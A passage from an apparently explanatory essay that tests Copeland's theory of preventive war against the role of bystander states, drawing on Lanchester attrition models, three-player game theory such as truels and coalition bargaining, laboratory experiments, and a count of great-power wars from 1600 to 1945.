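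Kress and colleagues think it is practically impossible, though possible in principle, for two of three remaining sides to gang up on the third and fight each other afterwards. As the victim neared destruction, the two allies would have to be almost exactly matched, and any small accident could then make one of them dominant. That would leave the other two sides worse off, so the three are more likely to keep one another in rough balance.

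The model's main limitation for Copeland's argument is that no side can stay out of the war. Every side uses all its fire throughout, so the model includes the danger of a coalition but not the bystander gain. The result also depends on each side wanting to weaken the others. In an appendix, Kress and colleagues assume instead that each side cares only about its own losses. The two strongest sides then tend to fight each other, and the weakest benefits because it is the least immediate threat. This benefit is close to the bystander gain, although the weakest side is still shooting.

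Models in which the sides cannot shift their fire give different results. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) uses the linear law and has each side split its fire evenly among its enemies. The strongest side wins a three-way fight, however small its lead. *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017) keeps the square law but fixes each side's division of fire for as long as all three survive. From some starting positions in this model, a side cannot win but can decide which of the others does.

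The threshold for beating both opponents together also rises under the linear law. Kress, Lin and MacKay put it at 3 in the running example. The attacker loses 2 while it destroys its first opponent, because both are firing at it, and another 1 while it destroys the second. Cangiotti and colleagues' version requires more than 4, twice the opponents' combined strength, because the attacker keeps dividing its fire between them.

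Kress, Lin and MacKay had the Syrian civil war in mind. They speculated that only a political agreement, or an outside intervention that made one side dominant, would end the fighting before all sides were exhausted. They thought Russia's support for the Assad government might be such an intervention. The government did gain the upper hand with Russian help, but it fell in December 2024 to rebels it had not destroyed.

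### What the models leave out

The simple models leave out the economies that supply the armies. The three-way models leave out recruitment, and none of the thresholds above accounts for new weapons or borrowed money. In a long war, economic output can matter more than initial forces, so a state with a strong army and a weak economy may need a larger lead than these thresholds.

These calculations also leave out geography. A bystander across an ocean cannot use all its strength against the attacker. If only 70 percent of that strength could reach the attacker's territory, the attacker would need a superiority of 1.22 to be safe after the war, compared with 1.41 against a neighbour.

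Most wars stop before one side has nothing left. If the rival gives up after losing half its strength, an attacker that starts at 1.2 keeps 0.83, compared with 0.66 in a fight to the finish, and the threshold for ending level with the bystander drops to 1.32. But the rival survives with half its strength and may start growing again. Unless the peace terms prevent this, the war has only delayed the rival's growth.

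These calculations apply even less to wars against nuclear-armed states. Under the square law, a superior attacker's losses are low because the defender does less and less damage as its forces shrink. But a state that has lost nearly everything else can still destroy the attacker's largest cities with a few surviving nuclear warheads. Against such a rival, no ratio of conventional strength keeps the attacker's losses low, whether or not there is a bystander.

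## Three-player games in which a third state prevents or causes war

Models of attrition calculate the losses in a war between given opponents, but a third state can also wait, pick a side, or join an attack. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models these options directly. Its three-player models give conflicting results, with the third player keeping the peace in some and causing a war that two players alone would have avoided in others.

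### A duel among three

The simplest case is the truel, a duel among three people. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* models three players who hit their targets 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time. In each round, a randomly chosen player picks a target and shoots, and the game continues until one player is left.

| Player | Hit rate | Chance of survival if all pick targets at random | Chance of survival if all aim at their strongest opponent |
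|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 100% | 43% | 29% |
| Middle player | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| Weakest | 50% | 22% | 36% |

When all three players aim at their strongest opponent, nobody fires at the weakest until one of the others is dead, so the weakest always reaches the final duel. It has only a 38 percent chance of winning that duel against the middle player and 33 percent against the best shot, but each of its opponents must first survive being a target. Both other players aim at the best shot, who dies first 57 percent of the time.

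No player can do better by being the only one to change target. The best shooter's chance would fall from 29 to 24 percent if it aimed at the weakest player, and the weakest player's chance would fall from 36 to 35 percent if it aimed at the middle player.

The weakest player doesn't always have the best chance of winning. If the best shot never misses, the weakest is more likely to win than the best shot only if it hits more than about 41 percent of the time. In *Distribution of winners in truel games*, Toral and Amengual calculated that the best shots would still win most often if players with randomly drawn hit rates met in many such truels. Extra players do lower the best shot's chances, because everyone else aims at it.

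Under a fixed firing order, the weakest player may do better by missing on purpose. Suppose it shoots first, the middle player second and the best shot third. If the weakest kills the best shot, the middle player fires next, and the weakest is its only target. If the weakest fires in the air, the middle player shoots at the best shot, and the weakest then fires first at whichever of them survives. With the same hit rates, the weakest has a 54 percent chance of winning if it fires in the air, compared with 33 percent if it aims at the best shot.

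Write a, b and c for the hit rates from best to worst. Toral and Amengual's analysis implies that the weakest should fire in the air when

a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) − b²c − ab(1 − bc) < 0.

With hit rates of 100, 80 and 50 percent, the left side is −0.78. With 100, 30 and 20 percent, it is +0.09, and the weakest player should shoot to kill, because a middle player who hits only 30 percent of the time is unlikely to kill the best shooter and is not very dangerous afterwards. When chance picks the next shooter, no player has a reason to miss on purpose, since a hit doesn't give an opponent the next turn.

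The weakest player in a truel gains by holding fire because one opponent eliminates the other and the weakest then shoots next. This differs from Copeland's reason for holding back, since the survivor of the first exchange is not weakened and shoots as accurately as before.

### Why three near-equals may not be safe

Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, study a ruling clique of three, such as a junta, whose members divide the spoils of office in proportion to their power. If a side with strength a attacks a side with strength d, it wins with probability

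a^α / (a^α + d^α).

The number α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. A side with 60 units beats a side with 40 in 60 percent of fights when α is 1, in 69 percent when α is 2, and in 96 percent when α is 8. Losers leave the game permanently. When α is below 1, the weakest member always wants to fight, so the interesting cases are those with α above 1.

Two survivors never share power peacefully in the basic model, and every player knows this when choosing allies. The stronger survivor would keep 60 percent of the spoils in peace but has a 69 percent chance of taking everything by war, so it attacks.

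In an earlier model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, the stronger side always wins. As long as no member is stronger than the other two together, the weaker partner in any plot refuses to join because it knows it would be the next victim, so the peace holds. If luck also affects who wins, the weaker partner may think the final fight against the stronger one is worth the risk. The next table gives each member's chance of ending up with everything when all three are equal and α is 2.

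| What happens | Attacker | Victim | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace (share of the spoils) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One attacks and the third stays out | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| One attacks and the third helps the victim | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Two attack together | 40% each | 20% | – |

When three states are nearly equal, none gains by attacking alone, which agrees with Copeland's view that rough equality restrains a declining state. But any two gain by attacking the third together.

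Polborn and Polborn conclude that peace among three states is rare and requires substantial differences in power. It lasts mostly when the two weaker states together are barely stronger than the strongest. For example, power shares of 24, 27 and 49 percent are stable when α is 1.2, because every possible plot leaves at least one plotter slightly worse off. The stable combinations change with α, and there are practically none when α is above 20.

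A member can also start a war that its ally did not want. If the shares are 25, 35 and 40 percent and α is 8, the weakest member would refuse to plot with the middle one, because it would give up a quarter of the spoils for a 6 percent chance of winning. But if the middle member attacks the strongest anyway, peace is no longer possible. The weakest then joins the attack, because its chance of winning is 6 percent if it joins and 3 percent if it stays out. The middle member's expected share rises from 35 to 90 percent. Polborn and Polborn mention a similar reading of 1914, in which Serbia and Austria started a war that Russia and Germany would enter once it had begun, but they don't offer the model as an account of wars between states.

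### What attrition would change

In this model the winner loses no strength, so the model leaves out the attrition that Copeland relies on. The third member in the table still gains by staying out, but only because it skips a round.

If attrition leaves the winner of each fight with half its former strength, a lone attacker's chance among three equals drops from 25 to 10 percent, and the chance of the member who stayed out rises from 50 to 80 percent. This is Copeland's restraint, and it is strong. But two members who attack together still have a 40 percent chance each, provided they lose the same proportion of their strength, because their final fight is as even as before and nobody has stayed out to profit from their losses. Attrition therefore deters a lone attacker much better than it deters a pair. In practice, the main obstacle to such a pair may be getting each partner to do its share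 of the fighting.

Polborn and Polborn do consider another kind of loss, in which fighting destroys part of the prize, and destroys the most when the sides are evenly matched. In their example the shares are 10, 40 and 50 percent, and α is 2.2. If war destroys nothing and the strongest member attacks the weakest, the middle member should help the weakest, because otherwise it will be attacked next. It has a 48 percent chance of winning everything if it helps and 40 percent if it doesn't. If war is destructive, the two strongest members would rather live in peace once the weakest is gone than destroy what they hold. The middle member can then expect 44 percent of the original prize if it stays out and only 20 percent if it helps, so it stays out.

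Polborn and Polborn present this as a case in which costs turn peace into war. By their own formula, however, the strongest member would have attacked anyway, starting with the middle member. The weakest does slightly better by staying out of that fight than by joining it (3.5 percent against 2.3), and the strongest has a 60 percent chance of winning everything. Peace may therefore be even rarer in the model than they report. The effect of costs on the middle member holds either way, and it counts against the assumption that costlier wars always make third parties a stronger restraint.

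A bystander that counts on a lasting peace with the winner can also be wrong. In 36 BC Mark Antony stood aside while Octavian removed Lepidus, the weakest of the three men who then ruled Rome, and Octavian later defeated Antony.

### Bargains that cannot satisfy everyone

States can often avoid war by making concessions to one another, which members of the clique cannot do. In Fearon's two-state model, both states always prefer some deal to war unless they misjudge each other or face a commitment problem. Gallop's *More dangerous than dyads* (2016) removes both problems, adds a third state, and finds that war can still occur.

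The states dispute a single policy that will apply to all of them, which Gallop represents as a point on a line. Suppose that three equally strong states, A, B and C, want the policy set at 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Each state's payoff falls by the distance between the policy and the point it wants, and the winner of a war sets the policy. War lowers A's payoff by a further 0.125, C's by 0.1 and B's by 0.5, so B would accept almost any policy rather than fight.

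If A fights B, it wins half the time and otherwise gets a policy of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.25. Including the cost of war, A prefers any policy up to 0.375 to a war against B. If C fights A, it loses 0.5 on average plus the cost of 0.1, so it rejects any policy below 0.4. No policy satisfies both states. This cannot happen with only two states, because both compare an offer with the same war, whereas here A compares it with a war against B and C with a war against A.

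That calculation leaves out what C would do if A attacked B. With these numbers C would gain by joining, so A would face a three-way war in which each state has a one-in-three chance of winning. A's average loss would then be 0.5, and adding its cost of war gives 0.625, the highest policy it will accept. Policies between 0.4 and 0.625 therefore no longer lead to war, because the prospect of C joining removes the danger that C's presence created.

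The threat can fail. Suppose B wants a policy of 0.1 and is three times as strong as each of the others. A has little to fear from a general war, because B would probably win it and choose a policy acceptable to A. A therefore accepts at most 0.385 even when it expects C to join, but C still insists on 0.4, so war follows.

Gallop ran 6,888,000 combinations of strength, costs and preferences, and 75,051 of them, about 1 percent, ended in war. That share depends on the ranges of values in the simulation, so it doesn't estimate how often real disputes end in war. The more useful result is that war was more common when the states wanted very different policies and when they were evenly matched, which again goes against the idea that near-equals are safe. Gallop also cites data in which disputes among more than two states became wars about 15 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for disputes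 between two. This is weak support for the model, because a dispute that already looks likely to become a war tends to draw in more states.

Gallop shows that the result does not hold for territory or anything else that three states can divide and own separately, because some division always satisfies all of them. Krainin (2014), in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, likewise finds that war never occurs among three fully informed players when nothing changes over time, although the threat of war determines who allies with whom. These models disagree less than they appear to, and the disagreement depends on what is at stake. Great powers can divide land, but they cannot divide the right to have a certain weapon or the position of strongest power in twenty years.

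A third state can also affect the risk of war when states are unsure whether their enemies would fight. In *War and diplomacy on the world stage* (Wolford 2020), a third party can make war less attractive by opposing it diplomatically, and a state can avoid that opposition by showing restraint. The threat of modest opposition discourages risky bluffs. But restraint that reassures a supporter may fail to convince the enemy that the state would fight, so the enemy may risk war.

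### Unequal growth

In these bargaining models, no country's strength changes unless somebody fights, so the models contain no decline. *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (Niou and Ordeshook 1987) adds decline by letting countries grow at different rates in a balance-of-power game. In such games, countries hold resources, and any coalition that is strong enough can take the resources of those outside it. Polborn and Polborn report that in Niou and Ordeshook's 1990 version, a distribution is stable only if one country holds exactly half of all resources. The others can just hold that country off if they stay together. None of them will help it rob another, because any gain would put it above half and let it take its partner's resources too.

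Unequal growth can create a motive for preventive war in a three-player game. For example, three countries hold 45, 30 and 25 units, and the first will soon grow to 60 while the others stay the same. The other two together now outweigh the first by 55 to 45, but once it grows, it will be stronger than both combined and could take everything they have. They can therefore stop it by force only if they act before then.

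Neither of the two declining countries is close to matching its target, let alone clearly superior to it, so each needs a partner. Copeland's threshold applies to a state that fights alone. Where coalitions form easily, a weak declining state can meet it by adding a partner's strength to its own. The two still have to agree on how to divide the spoils, since whichever ends up with more than half can turn on the other. The rising country could also avoid the attack by handing over 2.5 units today. If it then grew by the same 15 units, it would end with exactly half of the total and could not overpower the others.

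### War on two fronts

Geography often determines which states can be bystanders. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao 2020) puts three states in a row, so that the central state can fight either neighbour but the western and eastern states cannot reach each other. If the two fronts have no effect on each other, all three states make peace, for the reasons Fearon gives. War spreads when an outcome in the west changes the balance in the east.

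In Nakao's first version, the central state does not know how much a war would cost the western state, offers too little, and ends up fighting it. The eastern state can join at once or wait for the result. Let p be the central state's chance of winning in the west, and q the eastern state's chance of winning if it fights now. That chance changes to q₁ if the central state wins in the west and to q₂ if it loses. The eastern state joins at once when

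p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂ < q.

Suppose the eastern state has a 50 percent chance of beating the central state now, 20 percent if the central state first wins in the west, and 70 percent if the central state loses there. If the central state is 60 percent likely to win in the west, waiting gives the eastern state a 40 percent chance on average, so it joins the war. If the central state is only 30 percent likely to win, waiting gives the eastern state a 55 percent chance, so it lets the others fight. Nakao's historical case is Russia, which challenged Napoleon while a war in Spain and Portugal tied down French troops.

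Whether the eastern state joins the war or stands aside depends on q₁, and so on whether victory strengthens or weakens the central state. Nakao assumes that a victorious central state can send its whole army east, so victory makes it more dangerous. If victory instead wore out that army, as Copeland expects, q₁ could be higher than q, and the eastern state would then always do better to wait.

In the second version, the eastern state needs time to mobilise, and the central state deliberately provokes a war in the west by demanding more than the western state will accept. It hopes to win quickly and then turn east with all its forces. Suppose that a quick western war would raise the central state's average chance of winning in the east from 50 to 65 percent, that the chance of the war ending quickly is 60 percent, and that the eastern dispute is worth 100 units. The expected gain is 0.15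 × 0.6 × 100 = 9 units. The central state attacks if a western war would cost the two sides less than 9 units in total, because it could have kept the saving from avoiding those costs in a peaceful deal. Nakao compares this with the German plan to defeat France within the six weeks that Russia was expected to need. In this model, the western state may be attacked even if it threatens nobody, because of the balance between the central and eastern states.

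Two features of the models make war more likely. The outer states cannot fight each other, so neither worries about what the other gains by staying out. In the first version, Nakao's formula for the central state's offer to the western state also has no terms for the eastern state. A central state that foresaw a second front would offer the western state more to avoid it, which would prevent some of these wars.

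### Which assumptions decide the result

Four assumptions account for most of the difference between these models and Copeland's argument.

| Assumption | How a third state restrains war | How a third state provokes war |
|---|---|---|
| Victory is costly | A lone attacker would face it in a weakened condition | If costs also rule out a later war between the survivors, it can safely let the victim fall |
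| States can join late | It may enter on the victim's side | An attacker may drag it in, or strike somebody else before it is ready |
| Promises are binding | It can guarantee or join a settlement that everyone prefers to war | It can promise an attacker not to turn on it afterwards |
| Victory brings spoils | Fear of a stronger winner makes it help the victim early | A share of the spoils makes it a partner in the attack |

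Binding promises between two potential attackers can cause a preventive war, although between a rising and a declining state they prevent one, as political scientists usually expect. In the clique with shares of 25, 35 and 40 percent, the weakest state refused to plot because it expected its partner to turn on it, and this distrust protected the state they would have attacked. If the partner could bind itself to divide the spoils in proportion to their strength, the weakest state's prospects from the plot would rise from 6 to 40 percent. It would then agree to the plot, because it has only 25 percent in peace.

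The prospect of late entry restrains an attacker only if the third state would join against it and could do so in time. Polborn and Polborn find that a third member never joins the stronger side in a fight that one member has started alone, because it would risk elimination now only to face the stronger opponent later. This supports Copeland, whose attacker is by definition the stronger side. The finding assumes that there are no spoils to share and no promises to rely on. A strong attacker that can offer both, as Germany did to the Soviet Union in August 1939, may gain a partner where the model predicts a neutral state or an enemy.

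## Laboratory experiments on preventive war and three-sided contests

The players in these models calculate correctly and expect everyone else to do the same. Experiments with paid subjects test how far real people behave that way. The most thorough experiment on preventive war has only two players, and the experiments with three players don't include a shift in power.

### A preventive war between two players

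In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight in either stage cancels any earlier deal. A lottery then decides who gets all 20 tokens, and fighting costs each player 5 tokens. In the basic version, the declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and 30 percent in the second. Only the declining player can start a fight, so, as in Fearon's account, it worries only about the deal it will get later.

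Let P be the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage and C its cost of fighting, with 10 tokens as the unit. Fighting at once is worth 2P − C. Accepting is worth at most 1, because the most the rising player can do is hand over the whole first pot. Once the declining player has that, a fight in the second stage would put it at risk for an expected return of only 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the rising player can safely keep the second pot. Theory therefore predicts war when

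2P − C > 1.

In the basic version, the left side is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the declining player should always fight. Each of the other versions changes one feature.

| Version | Subjects | 2P − C | Prediction | War in the first stage | War after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fighting (1 token) | 40 | 1.5 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Basic version | 80 | 1.1 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
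| Smaller shift (P = 0.7) | 80 | 0.9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Costly fighting (9 tokens) | 40 | 0.7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Binding promises | 70 | 1.1 | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | 80 | 1.1 | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 80 | 1.1 | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |

The war rates in the first four rows are in the predicted order, but they don't jump at the predicted threshold of 1. The rate rises by 14 percentage points between 0.7 and 0.9, where theory predicts peace at both values, and by 16 points between 0.9 and 1.1. Subjects chose war more often as it became more attractive, but passing the point where it became the better choice made little additional difference.

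In the basic version, the declining player gains only slightly more on average from war than from accepting a full first offer, which helps to explain why so many subjects kept the peace. War gives that player an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 percent chance of losing 5, for an average gain of 11. A full first offer gives a certain 10, which is also an equal split of the total. A cautious or fair-minded person might well take the 10. Any preference for fairness was limited, though, since most subjects refused the same equal split when the cost of fighting was low.

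The offers clearly show the commitment problem. In the basic version, rising players gave away 8.3 tokens on average in the first stage and about half a token in the second. They announced their second-stage plans in advance, but the announcements had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought.

Making the plan binding lowered the rate of war only from 56.6 to 44.3 percent, when it should have ended war altogether. Part of the reason is that in 42 percent of cases the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from war, and 60 percent of those offers led to war. But even offers of 11 or more led to war 32 percent of the time. Only the declining player benefited from the binding promises. Its average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens, while the rising player's stayed at about 3.7.

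War was less common with nonbinding chat than with binding promises. Many pairs used the chat to agree on 5 tokens in each stage. Declining players who had chatted rejected a first offer of 5 31 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent in the basic version. In theory such an agreement is worthless, because the rising player can break it in the second stage.

When fighting cost 9 tokens, war almost disappeared in the later rounds. The theory predicted that an offer of 7 tokens would be enough to prevent it, but declining players often rejected anything below 10, even though this left them worse off, and rising players learned to offer everything. Abbink and colleagues point out the awkward implication that the easiest way for states to make war more costly is to arm heavily.

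### Treating the bystander's gain as a cost of war

Nobody in this game stood to gain from a fight between the other two. Its formula can still illustrate what such a bystander might change. Suppose that the bystander's gain leaves the attacker worse off by L, again in units of 10 tokens. War then requires

2P − C − L > 1.

With P = 0.8 and C = 0.3, the left side is 1.3 without a bystander, so war follows. Adding a bystander, with L = 0.4, lowers the left side to 0.9, which results in peace.

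The same formula gives a superiority threshold. The declining player needs a first-stage chance of winning above (1 + C + L)/2, which is 65 percent without the bystander and 85 percent with it. Under the contest formula that Polborn and Polborn use, with α = 2, those chances correspond to 1.36 and 2.38 times the rival's strength. Losing a fifth of everything at stake to the bystander raises the threshold substantially, as Copeland's argument would suggest.

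Real people would probably respond less sharply. The value of 1.3 lies halfway between the values in two versions of the experiment, which had war rates of 57 and 72 percent. The version at 0.9 had a war rate of 41 percent. If subjects treated a loss to a bystander exactly like a cost of fighting, war might become about a third less common, but it would not disappear.

They might not treat it that way, however. The cost of fighting is certain, and both players bear it immediately. A bystander's gain hurts the attacker only if the bystander later uses its advantage, so L has to reflect the chance that it never does. L may also matter mainly when the attacker wins, since an attacker that loses everything has little left for the bystander to exploit. If the loss of 0.4 applies only in the 80 percent of cases when the attacker wins, its average is 0.32 and the left side becomes 0.98, so the condition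 for peace barely holds.

### Truels in the laboratory

In theory, the two strongest players in a truel usually shoot at each other and the weakest often does well. Willis and Long (1967), in *An experimental simulation of an internation truel*, let players hold their fire, so of these experiments theirs comes closest to having a true bystander. The 72 subjects played in 24 groups of three, with each subject representing a nation. On each of up to 50 turns, a subject could attack either of the others or nobody. An attack always eliminated its target, but the target could make one more decision before leaving the game, so it could strike back.

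Attacks broke out in 75 percent of the groups, and 90 percent of the first attacks came within five turns. At least one more attack always followed. Most groups ended with all three players surviving or all three eliminated; occasionally one player was left, but never two. Aggression always failed as a strategy. Restraint succeeded half the time when players knew both who had attacked and how many turns there would be, but never when they knew neither.

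These results support Copeland's view that attacking in a three-power system is unwise, but they give little reason to think that people will therefore hold back. One difference from preventive war is that a declining state usually has years to decide, whereas here waiting was dangerous from the first turn because anyone could be eliminated without warning.

Hartman (1970), in *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel*, tested whether weaker players turn on the strongest. The analysis covers 40 groups of three male students, who played six games each. The players started with unequal points, such as 14, 9 and 4, and on every move each secretly chose an opponent to lose a point. When one player ran out, whoever had the most points won. The winner of one randomly chosen game received $3 and the others received 75 cents.

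Depending on the starting points, the middle player attacked the stronger of its two opponents 77 to 95 percent of the time, and the weakest player did so 63 to 87 percent of the time. The strongest player was less predictable, but it attacked the middle player more often when the two were close than when it was far ahead of both opponents. The subjects could not see or talk to one another, so something like a coalition against the strongest player formed without any agreement. But the rules required every player to attack on every move, so no player could save its strength while the others fought.

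Expectations about the future also affect whom people attack. In *How Trump Triumphed*, Castanheira, Huck and colleagues (2020) used a truel to model the 2016 Republican primaries, in which Donald Trump's rivals expected his campaign to collapse without their help. The participants were 129 students in Berlin. Each player had one shot, all three fired at the same time, and the survivors shared 15 euros. In some versions, one player had a 70 percent chance of dropping out even if not hit.

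The other two players should then ignore that player and shoot at each other. Subjects chose targets for both of these roles in four versions of the game. On average, they aimed at the third player in 2.55 of 4 choices in the two versions where it had little or no chance of dropping out, and in 1.56 of 4 in the two where it would probably drop out. People thus tend to attack a rival they expect to last rather than one they expect to drop out, which is also the logic of preventive war against a rising state.

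### When two may ally against one

*Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) studied how hard coalition members fight. Its 231 subjects in Munich competed in threes for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total effort, and players paid for their effort whether they won or lost. In some rounds two of the three could vote on whether to form an alliance. If they disagreed, the computer chose at random.

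Each ally has a reason to rely on the other's effort. If the allies split the prize equally and each cares only about its own earnings, the alliance should win a third of the time. The outsider's expected profit would be 200 tokens, compared with 50 when all three fight separately. This outsider gains because its opponents shirk, so it is not a bystander in Copeland's sense.

Real allies did better than this, winning 47 percent of the time when the computer imposed the alliance and 48 percent when they had voted on it. The vote raised each ally's average effort from 52 to 63 tokens, but outsiders also tried harder against these alliances. Ke, Konrad and Morath, in *Brothers in Arms*, likewise found much less free-riding among allies than theory suggests. An attacker that expects its enemies to shirk may therefore be wrong. Still, two allies in the Munich experiment had slightly worse than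 even odds against one opponent, so adding up the strength of a coalition's members can overstate the danger it poses.

Players who put in more effort than average when fighting alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. When an alliance formed anyway, players who had voted against it spent 87 tokens on average, while their partners who had voted for it spent 50. A state eager to join a coalition may be hoping that others will do the fighting.

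### What the experiments leave untested

No published experiment appears to combine a shift in power with a bystander that gains from the war. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered a follow-up to the Nanjing experiment, again with only two players. In their game, trade enlarges the prize but also speeds up the shift in power, and the declining player can impose sanctions. They expect medium integration to lead to war and high integration to favor peace.

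If an experiment only paid a third subject whenever the other two fought, subjects who care only about their own tokens would have no reason to mind the third subject's gain. A fair test would need a later stage in which the third player could use its advantage, for example by demanding a share of whatever the winner had left. The experimenters could then vary how much a war weakened the winner and see whether declining players demanded better odds before they fought.

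Even that experiment would not show how often governments would start such wars. The Nanjing students earned about $10 for an hour. In the basic version, a subject who fought and lost ended the round with zero and could not go lower, whereas a defeated great power may cease to exist. Abbink and colleagues stress that losing a few yuan is far from losing hundreds of millions of lives.

Experiments with students should be a more reliable guide to whether a change makes war more or less attractive to governments than to how large the effect is, provided that leaders weigh costs and odds at all. Experience also matters. The Nanjing students had 20 rounds to learn, and declining players in the basic version became more likely over time to reject low offers, as the theory predicts. Governments get no practice rounds, but they have expert advisers.

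Castanheira and colleagues argue that expertise should bring behavior closer to theory. They also had their subjects play against computer opponents whose choices were visible, and divided the subjects by how well they responded to those choices. When the third player was likely to drop out, the better half wasted an average of 0.86 of 4 shots on it, and the other half wasted 2.23. But the subjects knew every player's exact odds, while a government's advisers have to estimate them and may adjust their estimates to suit a policy, as Gamelin did during the Munich crisis.

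## The record of wars among several great powers

Real wars involved stakes that no laboratory can reproduce, but there are very few to compare. Copeland counts six major wars that began in multipolar systems between 1600 and 1945, and argues that a state with marked military superiority brought on five of them. He contrasts these with three wars in bipolar systems, each brought on by a state only about as strong as its rival.

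| War | Great powers | Brought on by | Main rivals | Marked superiority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peloponnesian War, 431 BC | Two | Sparta | Athens | No |
| Second Punic War, 218 BC | Two | Carthage | Rome | No |
| Franco-Habsburg wars, from 1521 | Two | France | Charles V's Habsburg empire | No |
| Thirty Years War, 1618–48 | Several | Spain | France, the Dutch Republic | Yes |
| Wars of Louis XIV, 1688–1713 | Several | France | Austria, England, the Dutch Republic | Yes |
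| Seven Years War, 1756–63 | Several | Austria | Prussia | No |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1803–15 | Several | France | Britain, Russia | Yes |
| First World War, 1914–18 | Several | Germany | Russia | Yes |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | Several | Germany | Soviet Union | Yes |

Copeland judged superiority war by war, largely from historians' accounts of the size and quality of armies, rather than by a fixed ratio. Even recent cases are therefore open to dispute. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, cites the political scientist Barry Posen for the view that Germany had no apparent military edge over France on the eve of the Second World War. Germany's victory in 1940 makes it look stronger in 1939 than its own generals thought it was.

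With only nine wars, reclassifying one attacker matters a great deal. If superiority were unrelated to the number of great powers, the chance that all five superior attackers would fall among the six multipolar wars would be about 1 in 21. If Germany in 1939 counts as an equal, four superior attackers remain, and the chance rises to about 1 in 8.

The count also depends on which wars are included. Van Evera's *Great Wars of European History, 1740-* also lists the War of the Austrian Succession, in which Prussia took Silesia from Austria. Prussia was the smaller state and was rising, so on Copeland's theory it should have waited, but it attacked and won. Adding this war would make the attacker the superior state in five of seven wars.

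Attackers in general also tend to be stronger than their targets. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (Frendem 2016) cites research in which states won roughly 65 percent of the wars they started and were usually much stronger than their opponents. Five out of six attackers being stronger may therefore reflect this general tendency. The case for a special multipolar threshold then depends on the contrast with the bipolar wars, two of them ancient and one from the sixteenth century.

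Because the list consists mostly of wars, it can show that attackers were superior, but not how often superior states declined and stayed at peace, or how often near-equals were tempted to attack and held back. By Frendem's reckoning, Germany was strong enough to be a potential master of Europe from 1871, yet it waited 43 years before going to war. Copeland can explain the wait, since he thinks superiority leads to war only when leaders also expect deep decline. But the list alone cannot show how much each condition contributes to war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* covers sixteen rivalries between a ruling and a rising power, including four with peaceful outcomes. However, it sorts its cases by pairs, so it provides little information about third powers.

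Hubris could also explain the same wars. *The Past and Future of War* gives as examples Louis XIV, Napoleon and the leaders of imperial and Nazi Germany, who already led the strongest state and wanted mastery. Hubris and prevention would both lead the strongest state to attack, so only evidence of what the leaders expected can distinguish between them.

### The Seven Years War

Austria wanted Silesia back. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Count Wenzel Anton von Kaunitz (1711-1794)*, its chancellor, Kaunitz, also aimed to reduce Prussia to a second-rate power again, so that Austria could not suffer such a loss twice. Austria was no stronger than Prussia and had already failed to hold the province alone.

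Austria looked for partners first. In the previous war it had fought beside Britain, while France had backed Prussia. Lumen Learning's *The Diplomatic Revolution* explains that neither pair had much reason to be satisfied. In 1756 Prussia signed a defensive agreement with Britain, and Austria then allied with France after two centuries of hostility. Macmillan's *War and Diplomacy* adds that Russia and Sweden soon joined Austria and France. Frederick the Great of Prussia saw the coalition forming and invaded Austria's ally Saxony.

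Prussia invaded first, so a reader could reasonably list it as the attacker. Copeland names Austria instead, which is defensible because Frederick invaded to preempt an attack that Austria was preparing. Either way, the case counts against the threshold, because neither state had marked superiority over the other great powers.

In theory, Austria's diplomacy dealt with both of Copeland's dangers, since France and Russia would be fighting on its side. Suppose that Austria, France, Russia and Prussia each had a strength of 1. Under Lanchester's square law, three partners who concentrate on one opponent keep √(3² − 1²), or 2.83, of their combined strength of 3, so each would lose about 6 percent. Under the linear law, each would lose a third, but the three partners' losses would still be equal.

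The war went very differently. France was also fighting Britain overseas, a new tsar took Russia out of the war in 1762, and Austria did not recover Silesia. Van Evera calls the continental war a bloody draw. Szabo, in a history based on the Austrian archives, argues that Prussia merely survived, and did so despite Frederick's decisions. If he is right, Prussia probably survived more because of the coalition's failings than because of Frederick.

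The case refutes the strict version of Copeland's argument, in which a declining state must itself be clearly stronger than every other great power before it will risk a major war. A weaker version survives, in which a declining state needs either superiority or enough partners to make up for the lack of it. Frendem states the condition this way for all great-power wars and gives another example. In 1700 Denmark-Norway declared war on a much stronger Sweden because it counted on Russian and Polish support, but Sweden forced it out of the war within months.

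If allies count towards the threshold, as in the weaker version, "superiority" comes close to meaning that the attacker expected to win, which nearly every theory of war predicts. The claim adds something to those theories only if it means that near-equals do not attack *alone* when several great powers are bystanders.

Frederick's own attack is better evidence for the danger of a coalition. The diet of the Holy Roman Empire had refused to get involved when he seized Silesia in 1740, but it voted for war against him after he invaded Saxony.

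### Systems with exactly three great powers

Motin thinks three is the worst number of great powers. He counts "central wars", which are intense wars that involve most of a system's great powers and could destroy at least one. Because a great power can sit out a central war, his cases can include bystanders, whereas Copeland's major wars cannot.

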